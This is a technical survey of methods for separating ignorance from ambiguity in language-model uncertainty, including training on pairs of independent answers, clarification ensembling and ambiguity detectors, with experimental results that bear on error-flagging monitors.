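When experts are asked to name a desert animal, a model that already knows how they answer learns nothing about the next expert's answer from seeing one say "camel". But if they are asked who received the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award and the model never learned the answer, it should switch to whatever name the first expert gave, because experts agree on such questions.

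No expert is present when the system is in use. The model writes an answer y, and the software computes the probability of y twice, once as a first answer and once as a second answer after y itself. The difference gives the epistemic variance:

epistemic variance of y = p(y) × [p(y given that y was the first answer) − p(y)]

Suppose a model has to predict the tosses of three coins, given only this information. The first coin is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. The third lands on one side 80% of the time, but which side is not specified. The peak probability is 0.5 for all three.

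| Coin | p(heads) | p(heads) after seeing heads | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 |
| Two heads or two tails | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 |
| 80% heads or 80% tails | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09 |

The variance is the average squared distance between the model's probability and the true one. The second coin's true chance of heads is either 0 or 1, both 0.5 away from the prediction, so the variance is 0.25. For the third coin, the distance is 0.3, so the variance is 0.09.

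### Why two answers are enough

A model that is calibrated in the ordinary sense gives the right probabilities on average over the inputs it cannot distinguish. Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if it also correctly estimates how much the true probabilities vary among those inputs. Their main theorem is that calibration on pairs of answers is equivalent to second-order calibration on single answers.

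The proof is short for one answer y. Take a group of inputs that the model cannot distinguish, and let q be the true probability of y for one of them. The two answers are independent, so both are y with probability q². A model that is calibrated on pairs therefore gives the pair (y, y) the group's average of q², and gives y as a first answer the average of q. The formula for epistemic variance subtracts the square of the second number from the first:

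average of q² − (average of q)² = variance of q

The argument also works in reverse, since a model with the correct average and variance can combine them to get the correct pair probability. For two different answers, a covariance replaces the variance.

Single labels cannot provide this information. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Barber about yes-or-no questions that each have one label. Without assumptions about the data, any range that reliably contains the true probability must also reliably contain the label, which is always 0 or 1. So no method can guarantee that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.45 and 0.55, even if the coin is fair.

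Multiplying the model's errors on two independent labels cancels the randomness in the labels on average. Let p be the model's probability of "yes", q the true probability, and y₁ and y₂ the labels, each 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Because the labels are independent, the average of (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) is exactly (q − p)². For example, if the model predicts 0.5 for a coin toss, the product is 0.25 when two tosses match and −0.25 when they differ. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, so the average is 0. Tosses of a coin with two heads or two tails always match, so the average is 0.25.

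Johnson and colleagues use this product to correct the variance estimates of any model that answers yes-or-no questions, even a badly calibrated one, as long as they have a separate set of pairs. The impossibility result for a single distribution doesn't apply to a model trained on pairs, because it also produces a second distribution that depends on the first answer.

The guarantees cover most inputs, but not every one. For example, if a calibrated model's estimated variance is at most 0.0005 for a set of coins, the true probability of heads is within 0.1 of the model's prediction for at least 95% of those coins.

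### Confidence in one answer

Variance is awkward when there are many possible answers, because it is always small for an improbable one. Johnson and colleagues therefore also define a ratio, which they call the cheat-corrected epistemic confidence:

confidence in y = p(y) / p(y given that y was the first answer)

Suppose a model gives each of 20 desert animals a probability of 0.05, matching how often experts choose each one. Seeing one expert answer "camel" does not change its prediction for a second answer. Its confidence in "camel" is the probability before seeing that answer divided by the probability after, or 0.05 / 0.05 = 1. If the model instead gives each of 20 engineers a probability of 0.05 of having won the Rosenblatt Award, seeing a name should raise that name's probability to nearly 1, so the confidence is about 0.05. The ratio distinguishes the two cases even though the peak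 probability is 0.05 in both.

Johnson and colleagues proved that, for a model calibrated on pairs, the share of its answers that the source would never give is at most 1 minus the average confidence. This is because the confidence equals (average of q)² / (average of q²), which can't exceed the share of inputs in the group for which q is above zero. If a monitor accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, at most 5% of the accepted answers would therefore be ones the source would never give.

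This target is close to what most monitors need, but it counts any answer the source might give as valid, so the answers have to come from people who know the subject.

### Tests on ambiguous photographs

Johnson and colleagues first tested the method on the CIFAR-10H photographs, each labelled by many people. The task was to predict what share of people chose each of ten labels, such as "truck" or "deer". They pretrained all the models on similar photographs with three labels each, then trained and tuned them on half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10H images and tested them on the other half.

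The pair-trained networks output a 10-by-10 table with a probability for every pair of labels. The other methods used the same two labels per image, but as separate examples. One measured the disagreement within an ensemble of eight networks, and another, evidential learning, trained a single network to predict a distribution over possible probability distributions. The researchers also tried a network designed to be sensitive to an input's distance from the training data, both with and without pairs.

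The table compares each method's predicted variance with its actual squared error, added up over the ten labels. The calibration error is the average gap between the two among images with similar predictions. For the harder version, the researchers added more classes and scrambled the middle of each image.

| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Calibration error | Calibration error, harder version |
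|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all uncertainty counted as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.521 |
| Ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.134 |
| Evidential learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.387 |
| Distance-sensitive network | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.112 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Distance-sensitive network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

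The ensemble was badly overconfident. On the harder version, its actual error rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but its predicted variance stayed at 0.014 because its eight networks failed in similar ways. The best pair-trained network predicted 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150. The distance-sensitive network identified 94.9% of the original images correctly with or without training on pairs.

Evidential learning performed worst on the original task, but its classifier was also less accurate, at 88.5%, so this test does not isolate the quality of its uncertainty estimates. The theoretical case against it is stronger. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) cites proofs that it cannot behave in some of the ways people expect, and a general conclusion that it is unsuitable for measuring epistemic uncertainty.

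The networks trained on pairs sometimes overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variance estimates, which are impossible for a calibrated model, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage them.

### Tests on sentences about pi

The second test used a language model with 19 million parameters, trained from scratch to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Each training response was a randomly chosen true statement about the digit, which could give its name, its spelling or whether it was even. Early digits appeared in training more often than later ones, so the model learned some digits and not others.

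Johnson and colleagues print the model's log-probabilities for two digits. The model had learned the 236th digit, which is 8, but not the 2,506th.

| Digit | Statement | Probability as first answer | Probability after seeing itself | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236th | "That is 8" | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.99 |
| 2,506th | "That's an even number" | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.53 |
| 2,506th | "That is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
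| 2,506th | "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.09 |

A monitor that used sequence probability would score "That's an even number" higher than "That is 8". The confidence ratio puts them in the right order. Its values are also reasonable when the digit is unknown. Half of the ten digits are even, three have names with five letters and one is seven, so the statements should be true about 50%, 30% and 10% of the time. The ratio did not always match these rates so well. "Sure, that's six" had a confidence of 0.25, although it should be true only about 10% of the time.

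Unlike semantic entropy, training on two independent answers does not require a second model to judge which sentences mean the same thing. The model still gives "That is 8" a low probability after being shown it, because another expert could word the fact differently or mention a different fact.

The researchers sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually slightly below 1 minus the confidence, as the theorem predicts. When they kept only the most trustworthy statements, the method let through no more false ones than sequence probability, length-normalised sequence probability or the size of groups of equivalent answers.

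A calibrated model's confidence cannot exceed 1, but this model's sometimes did. It once wrote that the 236th digit has a name with eight letters. Because the model had learned that such statements are wrong, it gave this one an even lower probability as a second answer than as a first. Its confidence, the ratio of the first probability to the second, was therefore about 15,000. A monitor that accepted every answer with confidence above 0.95 would have accepted this one. Johnson and colleagues suggest accepting only answers whose confidence is close to 1, whether above or below it.

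### A test of safe navigation

The third test was a grid game in which an agent can reach its goal faster by crossing a frozen lake, but one random patch of the lake is unsafe. The experts in the training data always knew where the patch was and avoided it. The input to the model, which had 85 million parameters, showed the patch only half the time. Each training pair contained two expert routes from games with the patch in the same place.

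Ordinary imitation would teach the model to cross the lake at random when it cannot see the patch, since experts cross in various places. With pairs, the model learns that the first expert's route shows where the ice is safe, so the same crossing becomes more likely in the second route. Crossings therefore get low confidence when the patch is hidden. In the examples Johnson and colleagues show, an agent that accepted only routes with confidence within 0.05 of 1 went around the lake when the patch was hidden. When the patch was visible, it crossed as the experts did, although it sometimes rejected safe routes.

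The result depends on how the researchers paired the routes. If the two routes had come from games with the patch in different places, the first would have given the model no information about the second, and the choice of crossing would have looked like harmless variety.

The same applies to unclear questions. Suppose a user asks when "that building" was built. If two annotators see only this text, each picks a building independently, and a model that learns their choices will be confident in any of the dates. If both annotators know which building the user meant, their answers agree, and a model without that information will have low confidence. A monitor would ask the user which building they meant only if the model was trained on the second kind of pair.

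### More than two answers

The paper with the X-ray example extends the method to any number of answers. If all the scans with a 50% prediction are ambiguous, two independent doctors will disagree about half of them, but if every scan is clear, they will never disagree.

Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if, for each group of inputs it cannot distinguish, it predicts the whole mixture of their true distributions, not just the mixture's average and variance. With k independent answers per input, a model can learn the averages of q, q² and so on up to qᵏ. As k grows, this approaches full higher-order calibration.

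Pairs of answers can miss differences between distributions, as an example with coins shows. One bag contains equal numbers of coins that land on heads 20% and 80% of the time. In another bag, 64% of the coins are fair, 18% have two heads and 18% have two tails. A random coin from either bag gives two heads in a row 34% of the time and three in a row 26% of the time, so even three tosses per coin cannot distinguish the bags. Four tosses per coin can, because the first bag gives four heads in a row 20.6% of the time and the second 22%.

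Whether this matters depends on how one measures aleatoric uncertainty. Two answers are enough for the quadratic measure 4q(1 − q), which averages 0.64 in both bags, but not for entropy, which averages 0.50 nats in the first bag and 0.44 in the second.

Ahdritz and colleagues also showed how to add these estimates to an existing classifier without retraining it. They sorted CIFAR-10H images into 100 groups by the classifier's top label and its peak probability, then recorded which sets of k human labels occurred in each group. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k grew, and using more than two labels helped significantly. The images with the largest epistemic share of uncertainty were mostly easy for people but showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops. Those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures.

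A monitor that sorted questions by peak probability alone would learn only the average mix of ambiguity and ignorance at each level of confidence. A model trained on pairs of answers can treat questions with the same peak probability differently, because its second prediction also depends on the text.

The number of examples needed for each group grows with the number of possible sets of k answers. Ten labels give 55 possible sets of two answers, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 1.25 billion. Johnson and colleagues avoid listing the sets by having the model write the second answer token by token, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will be calibrated.

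### Using pairs to correct existing scores

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct uncertainty scores without sorting inputs into groups. The method adds a little random noise to a classifier's average prediction and its variance, then fits smooth curves that predict from these two numbers how often the first label is "yes" and how often both labels are. The estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs of labels, which is close to the best possible rate.

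An artificial test used 20 deliberately undertrained networks. Their disagreement had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true epistemic variance. After correction with 20,000 pairs, the correlation was 0.74.

Ciosek and colleagues also used real labels from 300 tasks about weather sentiment, each with 20 workers' votes, to test how well the method could find tasks on which two new workers would disagree. Among the tasks it ranked highest, 46.4 out of 100 produced a disagreement, compared with 30.9 for a correction that adjusted only the average prediction and 49.8 for a perfect ranking. But they constructed the uncertainty scores themselves to make simpler corrections fail, so the test shows what pairs can add in a favourable case.

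Single labels cannot replace the pairs here, even under Hoarau's similarly named criterion. Hoarau calls a model epistemically calibrated if, whenever it reports a given range of possible probabilities, the average of that range matches the observed frequency. A model could pass this test by reporting an equal chance of "always heads" and "always tails" for a set of fair coins, because half of the tosses are heads. It would fail second-order calibration, because the true variance in the coins' probability of heads is zero.

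### Where independent answers could come from

Text for training language models rarely contains two independent continuations of the same context. A long passage usually appears only once, and any repeat is probably a copy. In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) extended pair prediction from categories to numerical measurements, such as those from a wind tunnel, where scientists often repeat experiments. They note that the vast majority of datasets have only one answer per input.

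They also proved that the method fails if the second answer is always a copy of the first. The model then learns to repeat whatever it sees, and the method returns the total uncertainty instead of the epistemic part. A fair coin gets a variance of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, as if it were equally likely to have two heads or two tails.

Even a few copied answers can lower the confidence sharply when a question has many valid answers. Suppose that one pair in five contains the same answer twice because two websites took their text from the same article. For a fair coin, the probability of heads after heads rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the confidence falls from 1 to 0.83. For one of 20 equally likely desert animals, the probability of seeing the same animal again rises from 0.05 to 0.24, and the confidence falls from 1 to 0.21. The monitor would again flag correct answers as errors.

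Asking one person for two different animals causes the opposite error. The second answer never repeats the first, so the model learns to avoid repetition and the formula gives a negative variance. So lists of valid answers, like those in MAQA, can't serve directly as pairs.

The Provo corpus has answers from different people to each prompt, but it is small. Groot and colleagues also used the answers as separate examples, which cannot teach a model what one answer implies about another. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs for fine-tuning and are optimistic that this will work for large models. Some outcomes can never come in pairs, such as a patient's health outcome, which Ahdritz and colleagues point out occurs only once.

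Ahdritz and colleagues mention that a developer training a smaller language model to imitate a larger one can get as many independent answers as they want from the larger model. Pairs of these answers measure the smaller model's distance from the larger model, not from the truth, so they can't show where the larger model is wrong. Probes trained on a larger model's labels have the same limitation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) similarly has to use a stronger model in place of the truth to evaluate the uncertainty estimates of groups of language models.

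*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) describes a related method, which trains a language model to predict a person's further answers from the answers that person, such as a student, has already given. Uncertainty counts as epistemic if more of these answers would remove it. Because all the answers come from one person, they can show what the model has yet to learn about that person, but not how a second, independent person would answer the same question.

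## Monitor studies: detecting ambiguity before acting on low confidence

A monitor given the number of valid answers to each question could treat low confidence differently depending on that number. In a hypothetical example, a language model answers 1,000 questions, and a monitor flags every answer whose peak probability is below a fixed threshold. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong.

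| Kind of question | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid answer (600 questions) | 96 of 120 | 48 of 480 | 67% |
| Several valid answers (400 questions) | 18 of 20 | 342 of 380 | 5% |
| All questions | 114 of 140 | 390 of 860 | 23% |

When a question has several valid answers, the monitor flags 90% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones, so a flag doesn't indicate whether an answer is wrong. Discarding these flags would return the monitor's precision to 67% and reduce its false alarms from 390 to 48, but the monitor would then miss all 20 errors on these questions.

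### Predicting errors with an estimate of ambiguity

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos tested gentler ways to use ambiguity than ignoring flags. They started with an error predictor, a small neural network that reads one or more uncertainty scores and estimates whether an answer is wrong. They then trained an ambiguity detector, which gives the probability a that a question is ambiguous, and combined the two in two ways:

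- Gated experts are two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones. The system averages their outputs, with weights of a and 1 − a.
- Selective prediction uses one error predictor and adds a penalty of λ × a to each answer's rejection score, where λ is a constant. It aims to reject answers that are both uncertain and ambiguous first.

For example, if a is 0.7 and the two experts' outputs are 1 for an ambiguous question and 3 for an unambiguous one, the gated output is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6.

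The team tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Two were standard assistants, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. Two were versions of these that other researchers had trained to give more varied answers, and the fifth was trained to handle ambiguous questions. The team computed the six uncertainty scores from a main answer and ten sampled answers to each question.

The first of the three datasets, AmbigQA, includes the question of what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, for which "dyslexia" and "anagram" are both valid answers. The second was TriviaQA, which a language model labeled for ambiguity. The third, NCQA, has yes-or-no questions on which sources conflict, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages.

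As expected, the scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. With all six combined, the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA was 0.72 for unambiguous questions and 0.50 for ambiguous ones.

### How well hidden states and scores detect ambiguity

Single confidence scores barely detect ambiguity. On AmbigQA with Llama 3.1 8B, they separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of about 0.54. Simple classifiers that use the final hidden state reached 0.71 to 0.73 across five models. This advantage nearly disappeared on TriviaQA, where the classifiers reached only 0.54 to 0.59.

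The trained ambiguity detectors had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA, about 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.61 to 0.65 on NCQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe the detectors' inputs inconsistently, listing only uncertainty scores in one place and adding hidden states in another. The results on AmbigQA suggest that the detectors did use hidden states. If so, they would not work with models available only through a commercial API.

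A detector with an AUROC of 0.73 can sort roughly two thirds of each kind of question correctly, if its scores for both kinds follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose the monitor in the invented example used such a detector to decide which flags to ignore, and the detector's mistakes were unrelated to the model's. The monitor would keep 64 + 6 = 70 flags on wrong answers and 32 + 114 = 146 on right ones. Its precision would rise from 23% to only 32%, and it would catch 70 of the 140 errors instead of 114.

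### What the gains came from

Adding the estimated ambiguity greatly improved some scores. The table shows the PRR for Qwen3 14B with and without gated experts. CoCoA multiplies the model's confidence-based uncertainty about its main answer by a measure of how much that answer differs from the sampled answers.

| Score | AmbigQA, alone | AmbigQA, gated | TriviaQA, alone | TriviaQA, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
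| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.641 | 0.759 |
| Semantic energy | 0.392 | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.778 |
| Highest sequence probability | 0.483 | 0.512 | 0.738 | 0.758 |
| CoCoA | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.753 | 0.773 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.204 | 0.568 |
| All six combined | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.787 | 0.795 |

Most of the gains above 0.10 were for scores that started low. With all six scores combined, gating added only 0.016 on AmbigQA and 0.008 on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the ambiguity penalty did better than gating, raising the combined result to 0.813. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, gating raised the combined result from 0.632 to 0.633, and the penalty lowered it to 0.620. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose each network's settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions on which they reported results.

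Estimated ambiguity often helped more than the dataset's true labels. For semantic entropy on TriviaQA, gating with the estimates raised the PRR to 0.759, while gating with the labels raised it to only 0.673. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more useful information than a yes-or-no label.

Another explanation is that the detector also picks up signs of error unrelated to ambiguity. Among the AmbigQA questions labelled unambiguous, the true label is constant, so it cannot change how semantic entropy ranks the answers. Yet the detector's estimates raised Qwen3 14B's PRR on them from 0.538 to 0.594. A fairer test would give the ordinary error predictor the same inputs as the ambiguity detector.

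One of the paper's examples also fits this explanation. When it used semantic entropy alone, the error predictor gave a 73.8% chance of error for a question about the number of levels in Pac-Man, which has two defensible answers. Selective prediction lowered this to 0.0%. But the detector's ambiguity probability was 0.53 for Pac-Man and 0.44 for a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet, a small difference to cause such a large change.

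The results on NCQA are even harder to interpret, partly because there were only 234 training questions. The graders also accepted both "yes" and "no" for ambiguous questions, so all five models got all of these right. Rejecting the unambiguous questions therefore avoids most errors, and gating with the true ambiguity labels raised the PRR to about 0.97.

On the other two datasets, models made more errors on ambiguous questions than on unambiguous ones, the opposite of the invented example. Qwen3 14B answered 76% of the unambiguous TriviaQA questions correctly and 68% of the ambiguous ones, even though any listed answer counted as correct. By these figures, more than half of its errors were on questions labelled ambiguous, so ignoring flags on those questions would have been a serious mistake.

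### How many trivia questions are ambiguous

Much of the research on confidence has used TriviaQA as a single-answer benchmark, but some of its questions are underspecified. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) used Qwen3-4B to classify 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and the model marked 15.9% as underspecified. One question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". The answer key lists Mendelssohn, while Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Wagner, who wrote the second piece.

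The 16% figure is uncertain because the classifier was right on only 77% of 150 expert-checked questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite this figure and used a similar procedure, but their reported accuracies on ambiguous, unambiguous and all TriviaQA questions imply that about 48% of the questions were labeled ambiguous. The share depends heavily on the classifier and on how much missing detail counts as ambiguity.

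Huang and colleagues also had models rewrite the underspecified questions to remove the ambiguity. On Natural Questions, this raised GPT-4o's score for word overlap with the reference answer from 37.0% to 57.3%. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o's score rose from 75.8% to 83.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 76.0% to 74.4%. The rewriting models saw the reference answers, so these gains are an upper limit on what a monitor could achieve by clarifying questions without them.

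### Comparing answers to clarified questions

A system can also look for ambiguity by resolving it in several ways and seeing whether the answers change. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, had one model write clarifications of a question and another answer each clarified version ten times. They then applied the standard formula for splitting uncertainty, with clarifications in place of separate models:

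entropy of all the answers = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy after clarification

Disagreement between answers to the clarified versions now counts as aleatoric, because it means the answer depends on how one reads the question. Hou and colleagues treat the average entropy after clarification as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The table applies the formula to three invented questions, each with two clarified versions and two equally common answers.

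| Situation | Total entropy (nats) | Disagreement | Average entropy after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version gets its own consistent answer | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| The model guesses between the same two dates for both versions | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| The model names a camel or a scorpion for both versions | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The first result suggests that the system should ask the user which reading they meant, and the second suggests that the model lacks a fact. The third looks the same as the second, although both desert animals are correct answers. A clear question with many valid answers needs no clarification, so the method treats the remaining spread among those answers as ignorance. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic estimate assumes unclear input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

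The test used GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-4 writing the clarifications. Disagreement between answers under different clarifications detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.550 for asking the model how ambiguous the question was. When a small Llama model trained to write clarifications replaced GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.671. With the dataset's own clarifications, it was 0.898, so the main difficulty seems to be finding the different readings, some of which only become apparent after checking Wikipedia.

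The method did better on AmbigInst, a dataset the researchers wrote to contain obviously ambiguous instructions, with an AUROC of 0.813. They also propose showing the clarifications to the user as options. In their tests, the generated answers were more likely to include the one the user wanted when there were more clarifications.

### The spectral version

The disagreement measured this way can depend on which answers are counted as the same. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the groups of equivalent answers with a continuous measure of similarity. The method represents each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and fills a table with the similarities between all pairs, where 1 means identical. It then divides the table by the number of answers and computes the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues, which add up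 to 1.

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated answers therefore have an entropy of 0.69 nats, and two identical ones have zero. If their similarity is 0.8, as it might be for "extremely high" and "somewhat high" temperatures, the entropy is 0.33 nats. Semantic entropy would have to treat these two answers as either the same or completely different.

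Walha and colleagues estimate ambiguity by calculating this entropy for all the answers together, then subtracting the average entropy within each clarification. For example, "Who has won the most World Series in baseball?" could be clarified as a question about teams or about players. If the model answers each version consistently, all of the uncertainty counts as ambiguity.

GPT-4o wrote up to ten clarifications per question, and the tested models answered each one ten times. The table gives AUROCs for detecting ambiguity.

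| Method | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.533 | 0.461 | 0.606 | 0.559 |
| Clarification ensembling | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.717 | 0.697 |
| Spectral decomposition | 0.692 | 0.604 | 0.864 | 0.860 |

The improvement over clarification ensembling is large on AmbigInst. The AmbigQA test used only 200 questions, so an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.04, and the small difference for Llama 4 Maverick could easily be chance. The comparison with semantic entropy is also uneven, because semantic entropy used ten answers per question and the spectral method used up to a hundred.

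Walha and colleagues used total uncertainty to predict errors. On TriviaQA with Phi-4, it had an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.847 for semantic entropy. Their main experiments did not test the epistemic part on its own, so we do not know whether removing the estimated ambiguity would help a monitor find errors.

### Having a second model name the cause

A list of sampled answers contains more information than its entropy. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked to name the prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some samples name Arthur Meighen and mention that he took office in July, while others name Robert Borden and say he served until July. The samples agree about the facts, so the uncertainty comes from the phrase "in 1920".

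The method first samples ten answers and measures their entropy. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, a second model reads the answers and attributes the uncertainty to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. The prompt presents the answers as those of a fictional person called Tom, because earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.

There were no correct labels for the cause of uncertainty, so Nan and colleagues tested the diagnoses indirectly. They clarified every uncertain question and measured how much the entropy fell. If the diagnoses were right, it should fall most for questions diagnosed as ambiguous. These are the results on AmbigQA:

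| Model and judge | Ambiguous question | Both | Gap in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, judged by o1-mini | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5, judged by o1-mini | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B, judged by itself | 28% | 23% | 21% |

Every row has the expected order, but the differences are modest. Clarifying a question should barely reduce entropy when the model lacks the fact, yet entropy fell by 21% to 30% in those cases too. Some of these questions may have been ambiguous, or the clarifications may have contained hints.

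When the second model found a gap in knowledge, it also named the missing fact or concept. Nan and colleagues then searched the web for an explanation and added it to the prompt. On physics questions where GPT-4o had been uncertain, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 30% to 72%. Llama 3 8B improved only from 28% to 35%. The baseline prompts had no added text, so the comparison does not show how much the diagnosis contributed beyond an ordinary search for the question. In a sample of 40 questions, 23 answers were still wrong after the search, mostly because of faulty logic or calculations that a retrieved passage could not fix.

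None of the three diagnoses fits a clear question with several valid answers. If ten sampled answers include both camels and scorpions, the second model would have to attribute the variation to an ambiguous question or a lack of knowledge. A developer could add a fourth diagnosis, but someone would have to test whether the second model used it correctly. The initial threshold also excludes confident errors from diagnosis, including confident guesses about unclear questions.

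### Counting the answers that a model can reach

An ambiguous question gives a model a choice of answers only if the model knows more than one of them. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) uses the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 film. A model that knows only about the 2016 film has just one answer to give, even though the question is ambiguous.

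Their method, CircleClar, estimates which valid answers a model can reach:

1. Ask the model several times to list all plausible answers.
2. For each answer on the combined list, have the model rewrite the question so that only this answer fits.
3. Ask the model the rewritten question several times.
4. Keep the answer if it is the most common response and appears often enough.

The system abstains if no answers survive, gives the answer if one survives, and asks the user to clarify if two or more survive. Of these methods, this one is the closest to a complete rule for a monitor because it checks for both missing knowledge and ambiguity.

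Tang and colleagues tested the rule on four models, the strongest being GPT-5.5. The rule led to the right action more often than the alternatives in most settings. Putting the same rule in the prompt, without building a list of answers, gave little consistent improvement over a general instruction to answer, clarify or abstain. Most earlier ambiguity detectors, including clarification ensembling, performed close to chance at detecting ambiguity for the particular model.

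A single request for a list may be enough for strong models. F1, a score from 0 to 100, measures how well the recovered list matches the answers the model can reach. On AmbigQA with Qwen3-30B, F1 was 24.5 for a single request and 46.3 for CircleClar. With GPT-5.5, it was 46.9 for a single request and 49.3 for CircleClar. The check in steps 2 to 4 mainly removed invalid answers, and larger models produced fewer of these.

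Tang and colleagues point out that the check cannot catch an error the model repeats every time. They also define a question as ambiguous whenever it has more than one correct answer. If a user asked for any desert animal, both "camel" and "scorpion" could pass the check, and the system would ask an unnecessary question. A monitor would still have to work out from the user's wording whether any valid answer will do.

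*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) takes a less structured approach, showing the model its own sampled answers and letting it decide what to do. This improved accuracy for all six models the paper tested. But when Tang and colleagues tested the method, it was usually little better than always choosing the same action. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* also notes that it is still hard to tell whether samples differ because of invented facts or different readings.

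### Combining estimates of input and output problems

*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher AUROCs for "aleatoric" uncertainty but uses the term differently. Its system infers people's intentions from text combined with images or video, and the aleatoric score measures whether the text and visuals belong together. This score detected deliberately mismatched pairs with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.89 on two datasets. The epistemic score, which starts from the entropy of next-token predictions, detected wrong outputs with AUROCs of only 0.63 and 0.55.

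The system converts each score into a probability and combines them:

total risk = input risk + (1 − input risk) × risk of an error if the input is sound

For example, an input risk of 0.5 and an error risk of 0.2 give a total of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. On one dataset, where half of the pairs were mismatched, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.806 for detecting any kind of failure, compared with 0.790 for the input score alone. The formula could help a text monitor decide how much overall risk to accept. The monitor should also keep the two parts, because the total doesn't show whether to question the user or check a fact. Gao and colleagues did not test questions with several valid answers, so their results don't show whether the scores can distinguish those questions from ones where the model lacks knowledge.

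### Matching signals to actions

A monitor has to deal with an unclear question before it looks for missing facts. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. When asked whether the questions were ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When given only the questions, they typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

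Adding retrieved passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but it made clarifying questions even rarer. A monitor that triggers a search for every low-confidence answer may therefore make the model more likely to guess what the user meant.

The table shows what each signal can support. The actions are inferences from the evidence, because no study has tested all of them together.

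| Signal | Possible action | Extra cost | Access needed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low peak probability on a question with one valid answer | Retrieve a source, or withhold the answer if none helps | Almost none | Token probabilities | Misses confident errors |
| Ambiguity estimate from hidden states | Give confidence less weight | A small classifier and labelled training questions | Hidden states | Misjudges about a third of questions |
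| Clarified versions get different but consistent answers | Ask the user | Up to ten clarifications and 100 answers | Text only | Misses subtle readings |
| A second model finds conflicting readings or facts | Ask the user, or retrieve the missing fact | Ten answers and one or two further calls | Text only | Mistakes valid variety for a problem |
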